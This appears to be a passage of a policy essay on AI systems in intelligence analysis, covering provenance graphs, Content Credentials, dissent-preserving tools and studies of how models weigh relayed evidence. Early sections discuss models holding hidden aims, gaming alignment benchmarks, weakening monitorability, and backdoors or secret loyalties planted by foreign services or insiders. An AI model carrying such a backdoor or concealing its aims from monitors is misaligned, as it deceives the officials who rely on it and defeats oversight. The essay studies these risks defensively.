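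Monitoring a model while it works could help make up for weak tests. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehavior were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She notes that training may simply have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

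On this evidence, a current model with its own aims about war seems unlikely, but the tests are too weak to exclude it.

### Tampering by a foreign service or an insider

An AI system might also slant intelligence because a person made it do so. A foreign intelligence service could plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off. An employee of the developer or the agency could give the model a secret loyalty, so that it favored one person or government. Either would need access to the model or its training data. These cases require no assumption about the aims of AI, since governments have long tried to influence their rivals' decisions about war.

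The prime minister of Westmark would read the same summary whether someone had tampered with the model or its aim had arisen during ordinary training. The difference would matter most to investigators. After tampering, they could look for a culprit and ask who had access, and the tampered model might exist in only one place. An aim that arose during ordinary training would have no culprit, and every copy of the model might share it, including copies in other agencies and allied countries.

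*AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends protecting the computers that models run on and auditing both the training data and the finished models. It also recommends AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a model in case it is untrustworthy. As of February, Anthropic knew of no successful backdoor attack of this kind and thought one was unlikely to succeed. But it saw too little of how governments used its models to be confident of catching a backdoor in testing. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low.

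### Comparing one model with another

An agency can give the same intercept to models from several companies in a few minutes. If Westmark had done this, another model might have translated the verb as "reach." The analysts would then have known that the order was ambiguous, without having to find out whether the first model had its own aim, had a backdoor or had just made a mistake. This is a serious objection to the claim that slanted output would get through, because a second translation costs much less than a second team of linguists.

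The comparison's usefulness depends on what the second model receives. If Westmark's analysts had used the second model only for the translation, their estimate would still have been 55 percent. With the whole file, it could also have picked out the hospital report and traced the three reports to one driver, which would have brought the estimate back to 7 percent. It could have done neither with only the reports the first model had selected.

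Models from different companies can also share a flaw, as Chupilkin's experiment suggested. And because models often disagree for innocent reasons, busy officials might start to ignore the disagreements. Still, an agency that gave several models the full file and showed their disagreements to decision-makers would be much harder to mislead than Westmark's. The argument applies mainly to agencies that rely on one system or pass on only one answer.

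### Leaders who ignore intelligence

Slanted intelligence cannot change the mind of a leader who ignores it. If an AI system had slanted the assessments on Iraq in 2002 or Iran in 2026, it would probably not have changed the president's decision, though it might have influenced Congress in 2002.

Intelligence has had more influence on people who were unsure and short of time. Some of them, such as Admiral Sharp, were not heads of government. If a summary in November 1983 had presented the Soviet alert as preparation for an attack, Perroots might have recommended an American alert.

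Slanted intelligence may more easily hurry a leader who already leans toward war than restrain one. Trump reportedly attacked Iran despite his advisers' warnings, while Bush quickly acted on the false report about Dora Farms, though two cases are weak evidence. If the leader would have attacked within days anyway, as Bush would have, the slant would change only the date of the attack.

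## Tools that track sources and preserve dissent

Westmark's analysts went wrong because they never saw the verb's second meaning, the hospital report or the common source of the three bridging reports. Software can record such information and keep it attached to a claim as the claim moves up through a government. It can also keep disagreements attached, so a leader who reads only the summary still learns about them.

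### How a provenance graph works

A provenance graph is a diagram of a claim's history. Its nodes are sources, reports, claims and the transformations, such as translating or summarizing, that turned one document into another. Its links show what came from what. Building one takes four steps:

1. Give every source a node with a permanent identifier, such as a code name.
2. Add a node for each report and link it to its source.
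3. Whenever somebody translates, summarizes or combines reports, add a node for that step, note who or what did it, and link it to the documents that went in and came out.
4. Link the final claim to every document that supports it.

A reader can check a claim by following its links back to its sources. If three reports lead to the same truck driver, they count as one. If a source turns out to be lying, the reader can follow the links forward to find every document that relied on him.

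*Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) presents a prototype tool for intelligence analysts and demonstrates it on an invented claim that a cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*, had been in the United States. The claim was supported by the ship's own position signal, an article in a shipping newspaper and a Twitter post. A user can switch off any source or step in the analysis to see whether the claim still has support. With the ship's signal switched off, the article and the post still supported the claim. But both depended on the same kind of software, which picks out names in a text, and switching that off as well left the claim with no support. A fault in one program could therefore have affected two separate sources, just as a fault in one AI model could affect several agencies that used it.

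The prototype was less helpful for judging how much to believe a claim. Users could choose the lowest, highest or average confidence among the lines of evidence, so lines at 10, 50 and 90 percent would give 10, 90 or 50 percent. None of these settings let independent sources make a claim more credible than the strongest one does alone, and Friedman and colleagues suggested adding Bayesian methods for that. They had not yet tested whether the graphs helped real analysts.

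### The graph for Powell's claim

Following the links back from Colin Powell's 2003 claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons plants would have led to these origins:

| Support for the claim | Steps on the way | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 reports | BND interviews, German summaries, English translations, DIA reports | Curveball |
| Foreign services' view that Curveball was credible | Reports the services shared | Curveball |
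| US contractors' finding that the design worked | Drawings | The CIA's assumptions, or Curveball's sketches |
| One report | DIA report | An Iraqi asylum seeker |
| One report | DIA interview and report | A former Iraqi major, the subject of a fabrication notice |
| One report | Mostly still secret | A fourth source |

A reader would have seen that most of the evidence came from one man, Curveball, including some that looked like independent confirmation. Excluding his reporting would have left three reports, and excluding the major's as well would have left two.

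The forward links might have helped even more. If the DIA had linked its fabrication notice to the major's node, software could have automatically flagged his report, the October estimate and the draft speech, without anyone having to remember the connection.

The graph could not have shown whether the other three sources had picked up the idea from their interrogators unless the interrogators had recorded their questions as well as the answers. Two sources with no link between them in a graph may be independent, or they may be connected in a way nobody knows about.

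### Standards and signatures

Agencies need a common format to join their records into one graph. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published one called PROV in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic parts. An entity is a thing with a history, such as an intercept or an idea. An activity is something that happens to entities, such as translation. An agent is a person, organization or program with some responsibility for the result. Standard links connect them, so an agency can record that a summary "was derived from" a report, or that a translator "acted on behalf of" the DIA.

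PROV is only a format, and anyone can fill it in wrongly. Its entities may be "real or imaginary," so a record could include Curveball's nonexistent trucks. PROV also does not settle when one thing counts as derived from another. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. The problem is harder when an analyst reads a dissent and ignores it, because a record of only what went into the assessment would omit the dissent.

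*Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) applies PROV to arguments that AI helps to draft. An auditor can look up which evidence supports a claim, which version of the model drafted it and which person approved or changed it.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, designed Content Credentials, which add a signature to photographs, videos, audio and documents. The software that creates or edits a file calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash and the file's history with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that both are unchanged. If an editor combines several photographs, the new file's history lists each one as an "ingredient," with its own history.

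| Can a reader learn from it... | PROV | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| which documents went into this one? | If someone recorded them | If someone recorded them |
| whether anyone altered it after signing? | Only if someone adds signatures | Yes |
| whether the history is complete? | No | No |
| whether the content is true? | No | No |

If Content Credentials had existed in 1990, Hill & Knowlton's video of Nayirah's testimony could have carried valid ones, because it really did show a girl speaking to members of Congress. Television stations might not have learned from them that a public relations firm had made the video, because the core standard does not require a file to identify the person or organization behind it, though extensions allow this.

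People can also strip the credentials from a file. C2PA addresses this with an invisible watermark or a digital fingerprint, which a reader can use to find the record online. Many genuine files have no credentials, so their absence is weak evidence of forgery.

### Models that count the copies

AI models often make poor use of information about where evidence came from. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested models that answer questions from retrieved documents. When nothing contradicted the evidence, the models favored several paraphrases of one item over separate, independent items. A propagandist could therefore sway such a model by supplying many rewordings of one claim. Naphade suggests removing duplicates, shuffling the documents and retrieving dissenting views.

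*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could avoid this mistake if they were told where the reports came from. The researchers generated short reports on questions such as the position of a valve. Each prompt listed how often the sources had been right before and identified which reports only relayed earlier ones. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to match the correct probabilities on a set of examples.

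Even after that training, the models barely distinguished relayed reports from new observations. They scored 0.03 and 0.07 on a measure where 0 means treating the two exactly alike and 1 means distinguishing them correctly. Eight relays of evidence they already had shifted their odds by a factor of about three, when the odds should not have changed.

Huang and colleagues then trained the models on matched sets of reports. They penalized any change in the answer when a set added only relays, and any wrong change when it added a new observation. The scores rose to 0.78 and 0.77, and eight relays shifted the odds by only about 10 percent. The models still responded to new evidence. But these were small models reading artificial reports, and the provenance was always correct. Larger models might need no special training, and any model might do worse with the gaps and errors of a real intelligence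 file.

A model may also cite one document and rely on another, so *ProvenAI* (2026) argues that an audit trail should distinguish the documents an answer cites from those that actually affected it. An agency can test whether a document affected the answer by removing it and asking the question again.

Human readers need to know what their colleagues did not look at. Block, Esmaeili and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Visual Provenance Representations on Strategies*, studied people who took over an analysis from someone else. A display of the material the first analyst had examined gave them useful history without limiting what they investigated next. In Westmark, such a display would have shown that nobody had opened the hospital report.

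### Keeping dissent attached

A provenance graph can record disagreements as well as sources. In the prototype by Friedman and colleagues, several people or programs can judge the same item differently, and the graph keeps all their judgments. Combining them into one number would lose information. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) points out that when analysts multiply odds, two contradictory reports can cancel out. If one agency's evidence favors an attack by 4 to 1 and another's counts against it by 4 to 1, a leader who began with even odds ends with even odds, just as if there were no evidence. But a leader might respond very differently to two strong, conflicting reports than to no evidence.

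An agency could go further and use software that blocks the release of any summary, slide or speech draft that repeats a disputed judgment without the dissent and the main reason for it. The 2002 white paper on Iraq would then have had to include that the Energy Department thought the tubes were for rockets, and that Iraq already had a rocket of the same dimensions. Directive 203 and the newer estimate procedures already cover disagreement in finished assessments, but not in the summaries and speeches that officials later base on them. Software can't control what a president says, however, and President Bush left out a dissent that his own summary reportedly mentioned.

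Software can also compare a summary with its source. It would list the judgments in the original with their caveats, find the matching sentences in the summary, and flag any missing "probably," source warning or dissent. Even a simple program could have caught the missing "We judge that" in the 2002 white paper. It would probably have flagged nothing in the key judgments of the 2007 Iran estimate, which misled readers by the order of their findings.

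Automatic checkers have been imperfect at the related task of deciding whether a document supports a sentence. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) found that the best systems they tested, including GPT-4, scored about 75 percent on a measure where guessing would score 50. Today's models are probably better. But this test does not measure how well a checker finds lost caveats, because a source can support a sentence that omits an important doubt.

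Another approach is to assign an AI system to argue the other side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. A leader who can't see the raw intelligence is in a similar position. But the debaters had the whole text, could back their arguments with verified quotations, and were debating questions that had a correct answer. AI debaters could have argued over whether Curveball was lying without being able to interview his former boss.

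Finally, an agency can run several models on the same full file and report how their answers differ. The nuclear benchmark suggested that this would often expose disagreement, but agreement is harder to interpret because models can share the same errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

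### How close existing systems come

In July 2026, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues) reviewed 74 studies. Open-source intelligence comes from public material such as news and social media. The paper's standard for finished reports is that readers can trace every claim to a source, confidence levels match how often the claims are right, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst has checked for errors and planted material. None of the studies showed an AI system fully meeting this standard.

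Only one study measured how often an open-source intelligence system made unsupported statements. The rate was 4 percent, or about two in a report with 50 claims. The system's citations were accurate 96 percent of the time, but it failed to complete 11 percent of its tasks. The researchers chose the test documents themselves, and the system used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A current model might well do better on the same task, but it might do worse if an adversary had planted documents. None of the systems that investigated on their own had been tested with planted documents.

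People may not catch planted material either. In another study, ten professional threat hunters judged fake reports about cyberattacks genuine about as often as real ones. The fakes came from GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards.

Of the survey's 74 studies, 14 were about unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing, and Palmieri and colleagues analyzed only 48 in detail. They chose the studies by expert judgment, and the one they call central is Palmieri's own. They also could not examine agencies' secret systems. They found that nobody in this literature has demonstrated such a system, but that doesn't show that building one is impossible.

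None of the studies measured whether AI-assisted intelligence led to better decisions, so they offer no evidence on whether keeping a dissent attached would make a leader more careful. Palmieri and colleagues recommend using AI to collect and sort material while analysts remain responsible for checking it and writing reports. The CIA plans to go further and have AI help draft key judgments.

### Secrets, lies and false alarms

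Secrecy limits how far a reader can trace a claim, because an agency that protects an agent cannot tell every reader where his report came from. Code names let readers see that three reports share a source without learning who he is. Content Credentials allow something similar, and C2PA gives the example of a human rights group that removes a witness's identity from video of police violence. But if the same man sells his story to two services, each may give him a different code name, and readers will see two sources. A complete graph would also help an enemy spy, because knowing which reports came from one person makes that person easier to identify.

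The records also have to be accurate and complete. Friedman and colleagues assumed that every program logs its work this way, and warned that their graphs could otherwise be misleading. Westmark's AI system could have truthfully recorded that it translated a verb in the intercept as "cross" without recording that the verb could also mean "reach." Separate software should therefore save a model's inputs and outputs, and the agency should keep the original intercept so that someone else can retranslate it. Historians cannot retranslate the most disputed message of August 1964 because the Vietnamese text is missing.

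*Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes grading everyone who passes a claim along, as well as the original source. It borrows the method from hadith scholars, who judged a report of the prophet Muhammad's words or deeds partly by the reliability of each person in the chain that transmitted it. Under this system, the DIA's human-intelligence service would have received a grade for its handling of Curveball, even though it considered itself only a "conduit."

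Recording a source's claims accurately does not make them true. The BND and the DIA could have logged every interview and translation correctly, and the trucks Curveball described would still not have existed. A neat record might have made his story look better checked than it was. Investigators can use a graph to decide whom to question, but they still have to question those people, as the CIA's team did in Baghdad after the invasion.

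Automatic objections could cause officials to overlook real dissent. An AI system assigned to object to every assessment will object whether the assessment is right or wrong, so the mere fact that it objected is no evidence either way, though its arguments may still be good. The Energy Department's specialists objected to the assessment of the tubes only after they had studied the evidence and disagreed. An official who receives 50 automatic objections a week may skip the one from the specialists. In an experiment reported in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), people produced more original ideas when someone really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. Agencies could make real dissent easier to notice by labeling automatic objections and listing them apart from those of experts.

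The checking tool may also share the faults of the tool it checks. Suppose a model drops an important caveat from 10 percent of its summaries. If a checker misses one dropped caveat in ten, 1 percent of the summaries go out with the error. If the checker is a similar model that tends to make the same mistakes, and misses six in ten, 6 percent do. A checker from another company, or one that uses fixed rules instead of a language model, is less likely to miss the same errors.

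All these tools could also make analysts hurry. Edmondson, who works at the Office of Naval Intelligence, attributes the pressure toward speed and easy reading to the way digital platforms work, not to anyone's intention. The prototype by Friedman and colleagues colors high-confidence evidence green and low-confidence evidence red, and a busy analyst might look at the color without following the links. Edmondson argues, without experimental evidence, that analysts should make their "posture choice" explicit. A platform could have them mark each product as a quick reading or a considered judgment, and make "we do not know yet" as easy to submit as a conclusion. In August 1964 some of NSA's staff were unsure which battle their intercepted message described, but the translation they issued did not mention this doubt.
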